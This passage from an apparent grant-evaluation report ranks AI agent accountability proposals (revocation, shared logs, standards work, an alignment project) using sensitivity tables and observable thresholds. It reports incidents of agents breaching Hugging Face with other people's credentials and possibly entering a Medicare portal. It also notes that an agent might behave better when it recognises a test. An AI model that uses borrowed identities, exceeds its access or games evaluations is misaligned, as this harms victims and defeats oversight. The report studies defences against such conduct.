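| Weight on deliberate misalignment | Revocation | Shared logs | Standards engineers | Alignment project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 69 | 110 | 24 |
| 40% | 48 | 51 | 80 | 36 |
| 90% | 33 | 21 | 30 | 56 |

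Lowering the weight from 40%, even to zero, does not change the order. Raising it moves revocation above logs at 50% and the alignment project into first place at about 71%. Two reviewers who put the weight at 75% and 95% therefore don't need to settle their disagreement, since both would rank the alignment project first.

The next table shows how far one input would have to move, with everything else at its baseline, before first place changed hands:

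| Proposal | Change in pool | Change in adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation ties for first | From $10m down to $6m | From 15% up to 25% |
| Shared logs tie for first | From $20m down to about $13m | From 20% up to about 31% |
| Alignment project ties for first | From $100m down to $45m | Impossible |
| Standards engineers lose first place | From $20m up to about $31m | From 40% down to about 26% |

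A reviewer who misjudges every spending pool by the same factor still gets the right order, but an error in a single pool can change it. Revocation would tie for first if its pool were $6 million and for last if it were about $13 million, and nobody can measure the real figure that precisely.

The engineers' pool may also be growing. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the group writing security standards at the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, went from eight to 25 work items on agents in a year. Work items are a poor measure of effort, but if safety work everywhere had grown at that rate, the engineers' pool would be about $62 million and their proposal would rank last.

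A higher chance of adoption can move revocation or logs into first place, but not the alignment project, which would score only 60 even if adoption were certain. Evidence that the project's method works would raise its score more.

### Common scoring errors

Technical depth shouldn't earn points of its own, because counting it doesn't change how much harm a proposal would prevent. Reviewers sometimes count it anyway. Suppose a reviewer rates depth at 5 for revocation and alignment, 2 for logs and 1 for the engineers, and multiplies each score by that rating. Revocation then gets 240, alignment 180, logs 102 and the engineers 80, which moves the engineers from first place to last.

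Another error is to count all industry spending as if it went to the same problem. If a reviewer counts $1 billion of digital identity spending as spending on revocation, revocation's score falls from 48 to 0.48. The same reviewer probably wouldn't count everything AI companies spend on training models as spending on the alignment project, although it is about as relevant to that project as digital identity spending is to revocation.

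The hardest error to notice is counting one doubt twice. A reviewer who thinks hotels won't install revocation barriers may lower A for that reason, and then lower V because a scheme that nobody uses prevents little harm. Doing this to every proposal multiplies each score by its chance of adoption a second time:

| | Revocation | Shared logs | Standards engineers | Alignment project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
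| Adoption counted once | 48 | 51 | 80 | 36 |
| Adoption counted twice | 7 | 10 | 32 | 22 |

The alignment project rises from last place to second because its developer needs nobody else's agreement. The error therefore creates a bias against infrastructure, even when the reviewer makes it on every proposal. The reviewer can easily avoid the error by writing down V before discussing adoption.

### Signs that should change the scores

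Some of these inputs depend on publicly observable events. One source is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agent products, including their safety features and how they interact with other systems. The thresholds below are judgements, chosen to match the sensitive points in the scores.

| Sign | Where to look | Threshold | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt or refuse safety fields | The IETF's document tracker, developers' documentation, later editions of the Agent Index | 8 of 30 leading agents sign all their requests and support revocation | Adoption of revocation, towards the 25% it needs |
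| Attribution fails | METR's incident database, reports by victims | Three incidents in a year in which investigators have both sides' logs and still can't find the cause | V for shared logs, which needs to rise from 3.4 to 5.3 |
| The law requires logs | The EU's Official Journal, CEN's logging standard | A binding rule that covers ordinary commercial agents and specifies fields other companies can read | Adoption of shared logs, towards the 31% they need |
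| Capable agents keep to their own IDs | Tests by METR, the UK AI Security Institute and developers | An agent uses another identity in fewer than 2 of 200 runs, or in more than 20 | V of infrastructure against deliberate misalignment |
| Products close the gap | Vendors' announcements, then their customers' documentation | One product revokes agents' authority at unrelated companies and has named customers | Pool for revocation, above $13 million |

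**Safety fields.** Adoption is under way but incomplete. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group adopted the signing protocol as a working draft on 1 September, and the current version is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs only some of its agents' requests and advises websites to keep relying on older checks. Even full adoption would not meet the threshold, because the protocol has no revocation.

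The clearest refusal came from Perplexity, whose browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon. Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon sued, and a district court barred the agent from Amazon's site. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August because, on the evidence so far, the user rather than Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. The appeals court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

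The appeals court did not decide whether agents must identify themselves, and the case continues. But the case shows why a developer might refuse to label an agent, because the label makes the agent easier to exclude. If a shop can't rely on computer-access law to keep out unlabelled agents, it has more reason to demand signatures. The engineers' 40% chance of adoption depends partly on which incentive is stronger.

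**Attribution.** Two incidents in 2026 came close to this threshold. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, it had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but still did not know which model was responsible. The case doesn't count because Hugging Face had only its own side of the record. An ID might have identified the wrong party anyway, because The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the agents also used other people's accounts on four services.

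In the Medicare case, people disagree about what the agent did. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) describes a review of the portal's archived code, which pointed to an address that required no login. The agent may have followed the address in the site's own code rather than broken in. When the article appeared on 25 September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. A shared format would have made those logs easier to compare but would not have made either side publish them. This is a reason to raise the value of a duty to disclose logs more than that of a shared format.

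For **a duty to log**, no law in force comes close to the threshold. The EU's main logging duties, which Orrick says will start in December 2027, would not cover most shopping or travel agents. They also would not tell companies which fields to record, though CEN's standard could specify some.

US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that platforms with at least 50 million American customers would have to admit agents that users choose and authorise in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". If passed, that wording would probably help the revocation proposal more than the logging one, because it requires revocable authority but no shared record. It would also weaken the motive for hiding an agent, since the largest platforms would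 have to admit it.

**Capable agents and identification.** The July attack is discouraging evidence, but we can't tell from an incident how often agents could have borrowed an identity and didn't. A controlled test would be more informative. Even if an agent never borrowed an identity in 200 runs, though, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, and an agent that recognised the test might behave better than usual.

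The result would matter most to reviewers who worry about deliberate misalignment. If they gave it a weight of 90%, the engineers would tie with the alignment project by preventing 2.4% of the harm from deliberately misaligned agents through their standards, instead of 1%. At the baseline weight of 40%, the engineers already rank first, so a good result would not change the winner.

Vendors are getting closer to addressing the revocation problem. On 5 November, Cloudflare published a framework called Trusted Agent Delegation with Tools for Humanity, a digital identity company. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* describes Cloudflare's example of an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank catches one client guessing passwords, it can only ban the assistant, which locks out the other three clients. Zhu and Wang's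 shared worker poses the same problem, because it must lose one person's authority and keep another's.

The framework is still a proposal, and its backers were only forming a working group in November. Another new protocol, x401, lets an online service request proof of who authorised an agent, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. Neither appears to revoke every copy of an agent at unrelated companies, so this threshold hasn't been reached. It could be reached soon, because about 13 more engineer-years of work on the problem would drop the revocation proposal to last place. Before making the grant, a funder should ask Cloudflare and its partners whether they plan to build revocation that works across companies, and what they would leave out.
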